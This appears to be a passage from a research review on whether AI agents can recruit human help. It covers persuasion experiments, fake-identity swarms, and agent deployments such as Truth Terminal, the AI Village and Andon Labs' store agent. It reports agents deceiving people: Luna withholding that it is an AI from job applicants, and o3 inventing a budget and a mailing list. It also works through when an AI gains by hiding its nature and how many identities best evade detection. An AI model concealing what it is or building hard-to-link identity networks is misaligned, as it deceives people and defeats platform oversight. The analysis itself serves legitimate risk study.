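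Studies of the brain support this explanation. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* summarises research in which a brain area associated with negative emotions responded less to unfair offers from computers than to those from people. People also seemed to put less effort into working out what a machine might be thinking. *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* cites earlier findings that people lie and cheat more when they believe they are dealing with a machine.

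Doubt about whether a machine will reciprocate still seems to matter in some situations. Without chat, about 40% of Anwar and Georgalos's participants followed a strategy of always defecting, and this strategy almost vanished once people could talk to the AI. A conversation could reduce doubt by revealing what the partner intends. (It may also make the partner seem more like somebody whom it would be wrong to cheat.)

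There is less evidence for group loyalty, the idea that people side with their own kind. The payoff gap in the bargaining experiment was nearly twice as large when most of the group had the "Human" label (22p a round versus 12p), which is consistent with loyalty. But two players who see each other as human can also more easily do without the third, whatever they feel about machines.

If guilt matters, people should treat a machine better when they know that a person gets its earnings. In an online experiment with 1,198 participants, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that people were considerably more generous and more inclined to reciprocate when a human would receive the machine's money. Godazgar and colleagues told some of their participants that an "AI" player might be acting for a person who had delegated the decisions to it.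 This barely changed the gap, which was 15p a round instead of 16p. Perhaps a person who might be behind the AI has less effect than one who will definitely be paid. An agent that collects money for a named charity might therefore do better than one with an unknown sponsor.

### What shrinks the penalty

Conversation has the largest effect in these experiments, and it doesn't have to be sophisticated. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2018 study in which adding pre-written phrases to a program roughly doubled the rate at which it and its human partners cooperated.

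The evidence on repeated dealing is mixed. Ten rounds of bargaining did not narrow the gap between "Human" and "AI" players, but there was little to learn in that game, because the "AI" players were ordinary people who wanted a good share for themselves. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. The AI had no memory of earlier games, so the participants must have been learning what to expect from an AI partner. Godazgar and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people learned to prefer trustworthy AI partners over humans.

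Rewards and punishments reduced people's bias against supposed machines in experiments that Yasseri and colleagues describe. People appear to think that fining a machine would work. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants did not believe that bots want money or care about being banned from a website, but they believed that bots are programmed to behave as if they do. An AI that could lose a deposit might therefore reassure a helper who doesn't know whether it can feel regret.

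Yasseri and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. Still, the studies that find people help an AI less do show some pattern. This penalty is largest when people decide how much to give to a particular machine, and it shrinks when the machine can talk, behaves fairly and has something to offer in return.

### People who get attached to an AI

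Some of the users whose protests brought back GPT-4o knew it was a program but still described it as a friend and found its replacement cold. People can evidently become attached to a system they know is artificial.

Zhou and colleagues found that people disclosed about as much about themselves to artificial partners as to human ones, so people's attachment to chatbots is less surprising than it may seem. People who confide in a chatbot every day for a year have had plenty of opportunity to grow attached to it. But Anwar and Georgalos cite research in which a message that made people feel heard lost part of its effect once they learned that an AI had written it.

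GPT-4o also illustrates the selection effect. Many millions of people used ChatGPT, and those who mourned the model were far more visible than those who didn't notice the change. Nobody knows what share of users would have done more than complain or followed the model's instructions.

The evidence on whether an AI label weakens persuasion is thin. Zhou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis that found no significant overall difference between AI and human persuaders, but its outcomes included how pleasant people found the persuader, and many participants only rated finished texts without talking to anyone. Another meta-analysis found that virtual characters had more influence when a human controlled them than when a computer did. A label may weaken persuasion somewhat, but neither result suggests that people stop listening when they learn they are dealing with an AI.

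### Disclosing or hiding

Nakamoto and the others benefited because people assumed, correctly, that they were human. An AI can get the same benefit only by letting people wrongly believe it is human, and it may lose their help when they find out. How much it would gain depends on the situation. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' bots did better when participants believed the bots were human. When Wang and colleagues repeated their own experiment without telling participants what their partners were, the main results stayed the same.

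Whether an AI gets more help by hiding what it is can depend on how long the work lasts. Suppose, in an invented example, that a hidden AI gets one unit of help each month until somebody discovers the truth, and nothing after that, while an open AI gets 18% less every month. (The 18% comes from the bargaining experiment, which measured money, not months of work.) Over two years, the open AI gets 0.82 × 24, or about 19.7 units. If the chance of discovery is 2% a month, the hidden AI can expect about 19.2, which is slightly less. For a one-month job, the hidden AI gets more, 1 unit against 0.82.

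Some real helpers might carry on after discovering that their partner is an AI, particularly if they had grown fond of it, and this would give an AI more reason to hide what it is. Others might warn people or report the AI to the company that runs it, which would also harm its other projects. None of these experiments followed people who discovered halfway through a long collaboration that their partner was a machine.

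The pseudonymous humans faced a different risk from an AI. If Nakamoto had turned out to be a little-known professor, most people running his software would probably have kept running it. Ulbricht's real name mattered to the police, but presumably little to his customers. An AI, however, may lose cooperation once people no longer assume it is human, even if it has done nothing illegal and nobody wants to shut it down.

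### From small games to large favours

Participants in these experiments risked a few pounds and often less than an hour of their time, and none of them could lose a job or go to prison. Wang and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to self-driving cars than to other drivers, but the advantage they gain is again small.

The games are least relevant to paid one-off tasks, because a worker who has already received the fee doesn't need to feel generous towards the client. They are most relevant to gifts, where people decide, as in the games, how much to give for nothing in return. Even then, someone who donates through an AI usually cares about the cause and may hardly think about who sent the appeal.

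In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, as in joint work, both sides do better by continuing to cooperate. But the game leaves out much of what makes joint work difficult, such as changing plans, arguments over quality, and a partner who gets bored. An AI may not get bored, but its maker may replace it with a version that behaves differently. A human collaborator would then have to decide whether the old version's promises still count.

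The closest evidence on help that puts the helper at risk concerns blame. Zhou and colleagues found that people hold an artificial partner less responsible for outcomes than a human one (*g* = −0.51). A person considering a crime with an AI might therefore expect to carry all the blame. However, the effect was clear only in online studies where people imagined a situation. Laboratory studies with real interaction found no significant difference.

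Larger stakes could shrink the penalty, since someone who stands to gain a great deal may not care who the partner is. They could also increase it, since people with a lot to lose may want to know everything about the partner. Experiments report averages, but a recruiter for dangerous work needs only the few people who say yes. The Telegram handlers presumably get no answer from most people who see their offers. Average results from ordinary volunteers don't show whether the rare person who agrees to burn down a warehouse for a stranger would also do it for a machine.

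## How much do persuasive skill and many parallel identities add?

An AI might overcome people's wariness of machines by being more persuasive than a human, or by approaching them under many names at once. Researchers have measured AI persuasion carefully, at least in short written conversations. There is much less evidence about using many names, but it may matter more, because an actor that can try thousands of times can succeed even if each attempt will probably fail.

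### AI against trained persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which AIs and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic, and the researchers scored each persuader by how much further participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

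The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, and many were highly skilled. Crowd workers could earn a £10 bonus for a top performance. The tournament winners were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people who competed over four rounds of persuasion. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers earned £140 an hour, and half had held at least 10,000 or so conversations in their careers.

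| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, nearly three times as much as the crowd workers did. In the main analysis, none of the 275 humans in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

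Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 points, on the estimate used for this comparison, to 4.1. The lead disappeared only when the researchers held the AI to a debater's message length and speed, about 55 words after a delay of about 92 seconds. Otherwise the AI averaged 294 words a message and replied in under a second.

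The most likely explanation is that the AI made more claims in each conversation. It made about 37 checkable claims at full speed and about 12 when slowed down, and the number of claims predicted most of the difference in persuasiveness between groups (R² = 0.89, where 1 is a perfect fit). False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell them apart.

An AI that wants to pass for a human in a live chat would probably have to give up this advantage, since nobody can type 300 words in a second. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was human or AI, or ask what they believed, so the results describe a partner whose nature is unstated. Many participants presumably guessed, because the slowed-down AI was rated as more human-like than the fast one. An AI that disclosed what it was might keep much of its lead, since the researchers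 cite a study in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### From changed minds to help

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the total it raised may not have been, since these figures are increases over what the control group gave. The money also went to a well-known charity, so participants did not have to trust the AI with it, whereas Nakamoto's early buyers had to trust an unknown project.

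The effects faded within months. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion survey conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the original experiment, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

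In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AIs talked to 14,779 British adults, in most cases about one of eight real petitions. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. A conversation about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, while opinions shifted mainly among people who did not. Of the eight strategies tested, instructing the AI to supply facts about the issue changed opinions most but produced the fewest signatures.

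So skill at changing opinions is a poor guide to how much help an AI would get. The petition result also fits the six human cases, in which the actors mostly found people who already wanted what they offered. An AI might succeed more often than a human at getting such people to act, but that would not give it a following among people who don't care.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing trust built up over time. It examines romance-baiting, in which a scammer builds an emotional bond with someone before asking for money. In its experiment, 46% of participants complied with an LLM agent's request, compared with 18% for a human operator, and participants also reported trusting the agent more. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026) describes these as week-long conversations. That is much longer than 14 minutes, but still far short of the two-plus years that Lasse Collin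 worked with Jia Tan.

None of these experiments measured whether people would join a project and keep working on it, stay loyal to a leader who disappointed them, or do something that could put them in prison. The stakes were £1, an email address or an opinion. People might respond differently to a larger request, because someone with something to lose has time to ask friends, search for the requester's name and think about it overnight. In the AI persuasion experiments, a rapid stream of claims may have left participants little time to question any of them.

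Researchers also paid the participants to take part, whereas a stranger can delete a message unread. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the main obstacle to this kind of persuasion may be getting people to engage at all. Contacting more people helps make up for those who never reply, but being better at conversation doesn't.

### What more names add

Parallel identities are online names that one actor runs at the same time. They let the actor make more attempts, present a different person to each reader, and make it look as if several strangers agree. Romance-baiting gangs already run parallel conversations to reach more people. This takes many workers, often trafficked or coerced, who each handle dozens of chats, whereas an AI would need only computing time.

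The best field evidence comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts there. For each post, software drafted 16 replies, a separate model picked the best by comparing them in pairs, and an account posted the winner after a delay of at least ten minutes. A researcher checked every comment.

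The abstract of *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that replies fitted to the poster's apparent age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics earned a delta 18% of the time. Replies written without that information earned one 17% of the time, and replies from a model trained to imitate successful comments 9%. Human replies earned one 3% of the time. On a forum, unlike in a live chat, a long reply doesn't reveal that the writer is an AI, so the AI could use more of its skill without seeming odd. According to the abstract, no user suggested that an AI had written the comments.

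The gap between AI and humans is probably less reliable than it looks. The accounts replied to 1,061 posts, but the team discarded every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478. If people who had not changed their minds deleted their posts more often, the success rates are too high. The human figure also includes everyone who replied directly to a post, however little effort they made. But the AI still did better than most experienced users of the forum, so it was probably good at persuasion.

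Fitting the message to the reader added only one percentage point, well within the margin of error. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes an earlier controlled trial in which a personalised AI changed more minds than human debaters did, though its advantage shrank without the personal information. The value of tailoring may therefore depend on the setting.

Jaidka and Ahmed also analysed the archive of comments that the forum's moderators released, 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. In 43% of the comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* gives the examples of a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A human can also invent such identities, but an AI can invent a suitable one for every thread.

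The comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the accounts hardly ever appeared together. The experiment therefore provides evidence about many separate attempts to persuade, but almost none about the effect of several accounts appearing to agree. It also didn't involve asking anyone for help, since people give up nothing by awarding a delta.

### Apparent agreement

Two laboratory experiments looked at agreement among AI agents. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024), 94 people discussed social issues with one, three or five agents, which made the same arguments regardless of their number. Three agents shifted opinions more than one did. Five did no better than three, and more people in the five-agent group moved away from the agents' position.

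Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, put 127 people in a group chat with three agents. On factual questions, people changed their minds fastest when all three agents disagreed with them from the start. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Some participants found the agents repetitive or scripted, suspected a coordinated push, and held more firmly to their original views.

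Participants in both experiments talked to agents in a research interface, so they had little reason to think the agents were independent people. Accounts that pass for unconnected humans might be more convincing. The accounts that complained to Collin on the XZ mailing list are a real example, and there were only a few of them. If a handful of voices is about as effective as a crowd, a thousand identities add little pressure on any one person and are more useful spread over many targets.

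An AI could also fill a community with its own accounts. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which people and LLM agents, paired at random for 40 rounds, had to settle on a common description of an abstract shape. When a third of the players were agents, the agents supplied 61% of the words in the final descriptions, but the group agreed less than an all-human group did. When agents made up three quarters, the group agreed again, mostly on the agents' wording. People at first resisted wording from partners they took to be AI, then gradually conformed. They had no stake in what to call the shape, so the result is better evidence about habits than about loyalties.

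Developers can already build systems of AI agents that work together on a task, as Song and colleagues note, but there is less evidence of agents coordinating to win people over. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, pursue shared aims in varied voices, adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision. Much of their paper is about what swarms could do. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components are already emerging, but nobody has shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. In many current campaigns, as *On Capturing the Narrative* (2026) describes them, AI produces the text and people select, edit and post it.

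### Why many identities can fail together

New accounts have no track record, however many of them there are. Platforms use this against fake accounts. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) lists account age among the signals that help identify bots. The Zurich accounts together earned over 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation, within four months, but that is only about 300 per account.

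Reputations also don't add up across names. Ten accounts with modest records don't look like one contributor with an impressive record unless their operator reveals that they belong together. One account can vouch for another, but this creates a link that an investigator can follow. An AI could build up fifty contributors like Jia Tan at once, but each would still need the two years that Jia Tan took.

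Platforms look for such connections, usually by checking whether accounts behave more alike than independent people would, for example by posting the same links at nearly the same time. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes newer methods that combine who follows whom with the meaning of what accounts write to find whole clusters of fake accounts. An operator who varies wording and timing can avoid simpler methods. *TeleTwin* (2026) notes that LLMs now make surface signals such as repeated content easy to avoid, and that bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy against a simulated LLM botnet.

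However, copies of one model share habits that are harder to vary than wording. In the shape-naming game, Chen and colleagues found that the agents' descriptions were much more alike than the humans' before any of them had interacted. On Reddit, the AI comments differed from typical human replies in every respect Jaidka and Ahmed compared, even though the Zurich team used several models. For example, the AI comments used outside sources more and relied less on personal experience. Groups of agents may also fall into recognisable patterns by themselves. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that LLM agents can reproduce the coordination seen in real campaigns without direct human control. The Reddit differences are averages over many comments, so they may help an investigator who already suspects a set of accounts more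 than a reader looking at one account.

Readers had not noticed the Zurich accounts, which became public because the team told the moderators about them after the study had ended. That one disclosure led Reddit to ban all of them. Reddit also issued what 404 Media quotes as "formal legal demands", and the university warned the principal investigator, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported.

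### The arithmetic of shared exposure

The earlier formula for independent attempts needs only a small change to allow for this. Let *p* be the chance that one identity succeeds, *n* the number of identities, and *q* the chance that something exposes all of them before any succeeds. With probability *q* everything fails. With probability 1 − *q* the identities survive, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The overall chance of at least one success is therefore

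(1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The second factor is at most 1, so the result is at most 1 − *q*, however large *n* becomes. The table uses *p* = 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance for each identity.

| Chance that all are exposed together | 1,000 identities | 10,000 identities |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 57% | just under 90% |
| 50% | 32% | just under 50% |
| 90% | 6% | just under 10% |

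With *q* = 0.5, a thousand identities give a 32% chance of success, ten thousand give a 50% chance, and increasing the number to a million would add almost nothing.

Persuasive skill doesn't raise the ceiling either, because it affects only *p*. Suppose, generously, that an AI's skill triples its chance of success on each attempt to three in a thousand. With 1,000 identities and *q* = 0.5, its chance of at least one success rises from 32% to about 47%. With 10,000 identities, that chance stays just under 50%. An AI that already has many identities would therefore gain more from making them harder to connect than from making each one more persuasive.

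Splitting the identities into separate groups can reduce the risk that they all fail together. If 10,000 identities form ten groups of 1,000, and each group independently faces a 50% risk of exposure, the chance of at least one success is about 98%. But this requires the groups to be independent. If they run on the same model, all ten can fail together when a company withdraws it or a detector learns to recognise its characteristic behaviour. The groups also can't publicly support each other without creating the links that separation is meant to avoid.

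Treating *q* as fixed is generous to large swarms, since more accounts give investigators more to find. Suppose instead that each identity independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing all the others. The chance that nothing gives the operation away is then 0.999ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success without exposure is

0.999ⁿ × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

In this version, adding identities beyond the first several hundred makes the actor less likely to succeed. The chance of success peaks at 25% with about 693 identities, then falls to 23% at 1,000 and to less than one in 20,000 at 10,000.

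Both formulas assume that exposure wipes out everything an AI has gained. That fits a hidden backdoor or a long collaboration, where discovery undoes the work. But it understates what an AI could gain from paid one-off tasks and donations, because a worker who has already photographed a building can't undo that when the account disappears. For these, an AI could accept regular bans and carry on, as spammers do.

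### Human groups that ran several names

Human actors have used parallel identities for years, with mixed results. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran many fake Twitter accounts around the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, which those measures don't capture.

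They attribute some of this to the cost and slowness of human work, which AI could reduce. That seems right for the number of posts and for how quickly an operator can test different versions. It is less clear that cheaper posts would reach the other 99% of users, who may not have followed such accounts or looked at such material. If readers' attention is the main limit, a thousand more accounts would compete for the same readers, and many of their posts may reach no one new.

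The people behind Jia Tan had a much smaller task than the Internet Research Agency, because they needed only a handful of identities to convince one volunteer. A human team can manage that many, so an AI would gain little by adding more to the same mailing list. Its advantage would be running the same kind of operation on hundreds of projects at once, with separate identities for each.

Different human teams would do this work with different tools, habits and mistakes, whereas copies of one AI might make the same mistake everywhere. After Freund found the backdoor in XZ, investigators could reread the old emails and recognise the complainers as probable fakes. If an AI had placed similar contributors in hundreds of projects, the first discovery would give maintainers of the other projects a pattern to search for.

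## What has happened when AI agents asked people for help?

The AI agents that have openly asked the public for help since 2024 have requested money, party guests, shop assistants and people to run errands, which is much less than places inside hundreds of software projects. Each had a sponsor who paid its bills and could overrule it. These cases would not include an agent that passed for a human and was never caught.

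### Truth Terminal

Mowshowitz cites the chatbot Truth Terminal as proof that an AI could find money. Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, created it as an experiment by training a language model partly on crude internet humour and giving it a Twitter account. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen talked with it there and sent it an unconditional grant of $50,000 in bitcoin.

That October, somebody else created a token on Pump.fun that referred to a joke religion from the bot's posts. Truth Terminal endorsed the token, and traders rushed to buy it. Within weeks, the tokens were nominally worth hundreds of millions of dollars in total. People also sent coins to the bot's wallet, perhaps hoping it would mention them. The token later lost most of its value.

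Ayrey approved the bot's posts before they appeared and controlled its wallet, so nobody who sent money was relying on the bot alone. Andreessen could easily afford the grant. The traders hardly needed to trust the bot either, since someone who buys a token to sell it the next day is betting that other people will buy it.

Luck clearly played a part. Most Pump.fun tokens never graduate, and nobody has counted the chatbots that asked for money on Twitter and got none. Still, people gave Truth Terminal money knowing it was a program. None of the six human cases could show that this was possible.

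### The AI Village

AI Digest, which publishes demonstrations and explanations of AI, runs the AI Village, where several AI models work for two hours a day. Each has its own computer and internet access, and they share a group chat that visitors can join. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents raised $2,000 for charity before setting out in 2025 to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. On 18 June, 23 people came to the celebration in Dolores Park, San Francisco.

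The agents were bad at organising. They sent eight emails to venues. OpenAI's model o3, which was in charge of finding a venue, had invented a budget, and the agents did not learn that they could not pay until another of them had begun negotiating over a venue that cost $7,500. They considered the Oakland library, but it did not answer their emails and they could not phone it. A visitor to the chat offered to call, then pointed out that the agents could book online. On about the twentieth day, the organisers told the agents to give up on venues and choose a park.

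Next, o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days looking for it, while visitors repeatedly told them it had never existed.

People responded well when the agents asked for something specific. The organisers had supplied a livestreamer but told the agents to find their own host. Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had signed up to attend, and both said yes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had also asked on Twitter, where Larissa Schiavo volunteered and got the job. She read the story aloud, and the guests voted on how the plot should continue.

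All these helpers were already following the project or had already signed up. The library had no such interest, and neither did the websites where the agents tried to open accounts. Some sites asked for a phone number or identity document. Others showed puzzles meant to keep programs out, which most of the agents failed, and the Claude models tended to hesitate before declaring that they were not robots. Visitors coached them through some of these puzzles. (Other visitors distracted them, for example by asking for emails about budgies.)

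In 2026 the AI Village agents organised another event, and 15 people came. Two events are too few to show a trend, but newer models evidently did not attract more people.

### Andon Market

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses, signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, with instructions to open a store and make a profit. The shop opened in April 2026. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and staff.

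Luna had little trouble finding people. The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans* quotes Andon Labs' account that Luna wrote a job description and posted it on hiring sites within five minutes of starting. It interviewed about 20 applicants by video call with its camera off, for five to 15 minutes each, and offered jobs to about half. Two people became full-time staff. If those figures are right, several people turned Luna down or lost interest, or the shop withdrew their offers.

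Some applicants didn't know that they were talking to an AI. Luna sometimes told them only if they asked, and its advertisement didn't mention that it was an AI because this would "likely deter good applicants". News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that when one applicant remarked that they could not see its face, Luna answered, "I'm an AI. I have no face!" Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, told NBC News that he had been wary of the advertisement because the site carried many AI scams. After the interview he was impressed and "a little jarred", and he took the job.

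Luna also contacted painters through Yelp, according to the launch post quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store*, and arranged the installation of a security system. While trying to hire a painter, it once chose someone in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with a drop-down menu.

Andon Labs supplied nearly everything that required a legal identity. Its founders signed the lease and helped with permits, and the company employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the company wrote, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone," and added, "For now" (Fortune, 2026).

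The best-documented problem came after the hiring. Luna wrote a policy that three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days could lead to a written warning, then lost track of it. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once, working alone on a Sunday, opened the shop 68 minutes late. According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human*, Luna at first excused each incident. Once, when warned of a late arrival, it replied "no problem at all" and added that the shop was always quiet at that hour.

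Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to look for the staff handbook in its memory, and Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it that formal conversations had already taken place. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. The Next Web reports that Luna had been warning the employee and arranging extra training for months, which is hard to reconcile with the messages in Mint.

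The commercial results were poor. The shop's balance fell from $100,000 in March to $61,186 five months later, according to NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*. When two doctors visited in June, Luna was offline and the employee on duty could not take their money without authorisation. The doctors bought two mugs after about two weeks of emails, and the mugs arrived broken.

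Andon Labs also has an agent, Mona, running a café in Stockholm. Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the job, interviewed by phone and made the offer itself. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, repeats the company's account that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf that customers could see and called it the "Hall of Shame".

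Most of these details come from Andon Labs, which benefits from publicity. Barmann (2026) writes in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* that the shop has no clear purpose beyond marketing the startup. But the company has published many embarrassing failures, and reporters have spoken to the staff and visited the shop, so the basic facts seem reliable.

### RentAHuman

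Organisers closely watched the agents in these three cases, but RentAHuman, the job site mentioned earlier, is open to any agent. It launched in February 2026 and claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded the 303 job offers publicly visible on 20 February.

Of these, 204 came through the website and 99, about a third, came through channels that let software post directly. People can use those channels too, and programs can operate a web browser, so AIs may have written fewer or more than 99. A few accounts look automated. One posted 20 offers, typically 28 seconds apart.

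The median pay was $25 per worker. Although the site sells people's physical presence, more than nine in ten offers could be done remotely. One exception, posted by an account named "Clawdia", was for somebody to meet a man at the door of a Barcelona venue at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, with the explanation "I need a body", and 31 people applied.

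The total number of applications is uncertain. Mehta and Deshkumar give 50,953 in their text, but their figures for each channel add up to 29,953. The lower figure matches their calculation that 5.3% of views led to an application, so the higher one may be a misprint. Either way, many people wanted the work, and the median offer drew 29 applications.

Few AI agents that asked people for help seem to have got any. Their 303 offers advertised 12,049 places, of which only 295, or 2.4%, appear to have been filled. The study's breakdown by channel implies an even lower rate, 0.8%. The study reports 295 as the number of offers that had filled some or all of their places, which would be 97% of them. That cannot be right, because 168 offers were still open and requesters had cancelled another 50. Nine offers, mostly for social media campaigns, account for 194 of the 295 filled places.

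About one offer in six, or 50 in total, shows any sign that somebody got the job. Of these, 39 are assigned, nine are partly filled, and only two show both a hire and a completed task. The other 35 offers marked as completed show no place filled.

One of the researchers tried a job that asked him to follow an Instagram page. He did so and sent a screenshot with his application, but the requester never accepted the application or paid him. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that many requesters get free work this way. Other explanations are possible, since the site was two weeks old and some people were plainly playing with it (two offers promised about a million dollars). Requesters may also have closed offers after paying someone elsewhere.

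About 4.8% of views led to applications for offers that came through the automated channels, compared with 5.5% for those from the website. This could mean workers were slightly less willing to apply to machines, but they had little reason to treat the two groups differently. The site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 offers, including every offer from the automated channels. Workers who joined a site advertised as a place for AIs to hire people also presumably didn't mind much whether the poster was a human or an AI.

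Some people were also willing to do dubious work. The researchers sorted about 35 offers into six types of abuse, such as creating email accounts in bulk or posing as a software engineer in job interviews. An offer for a batch of email accounts drew 87 applications, and an offer from the account that wanted the impersonator drew 72. The email offer and the impersonation job came through the website, so the clients may well have been human. These offers are better evidence that strangers will take risky work from a client they can't identify than that strangers will take it from an AI.

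Other offers looked harmless. An automated system posted seven asking workers to phone an organisation, such as a public library, and send its opening hours to a web address where software could collect them. A worker would have no way to know what the information was for.

### Helping the AI or its sponsor

People who took these jobs were not necessarily helping an AI in any meaningful sense. One way to tell is to consider whether they would still have taken the jobs with the sponsor but no AI, or with the AI but no sponsor.

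Andon Labs could still fill two shop jobs with guaranteed pay if a human manager replaced Luna, but without the company Luna would have no lease and nobody to pay the wages. The staff therefore cooperated mainly with Andon Labs, which owns the shop outright. It matters that they accepted instructions from a machine, but the promise of pay that made the job worth taking came from people who could be sued for breaking it.

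Truth Terminal is different because Andreessen's $50,000 was a response to the bot, even though its developer, Ayrey, held the wallet. Ayrey would hardly have received the money for posting the same jokes under his own name. Schiavo was probably responding to the AI agents too, since she answered an AI's request without pay and would have had no event to host without them. Of all these helpers, she came closest to helping an AI for its own sake, although she could also see that reputable people were running the project.

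Sometimes the company running the experiment also helps the agent. Andon Labs' agents run vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. When an agent needs somebody to restock a machine, Andon Labs may do it for a fee, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Andon Labs wants the experiment to continue, so the agent's success in getting the shelves filled is hardly evidence of how strangers would respond.

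Sponsors also step in when agents make bad decisions. Andon Labs reminded Luna of its policy, and AI Digest ended the search for a venue. An archived post in Luna's name, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, describes asking its human "Board" for help when tools break or strategy is unclear. Outsiders who deal with such an agent can reasonably assume that a person is supervising it, which probably makes them more willing to help. People on RentAHuman have less reason to assume this, and the researcher who completed the task in an offer there received nothing.

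### Curiosity and commitment

Many people helped these agents because it was interesting. Someone curious about an AI's party needs no other reward for going, but may not go to a second one. Commitment means continuing to help when it is inconvenient and no longer novel.

When Luna was hiring, students of computer science and physics applied, some out of curiosity, and Luna rejected them because they lacked retail experience. That was probably sensible, since someone who takes a shop job to study the manager may leave once they have finished.

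Curiosity presumably brought in some customers too, but that may not last. In September 2026, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarised a reporter's visit under a headline about an absence of customers and heavy losses. A gift shop that depends on passers-by can lose customers for many reasons, so this doesn't prove that people tired of the AI. But if an AI manager had lasting appeal, it would probably show up in sales, and the shop has yet to make a profit.

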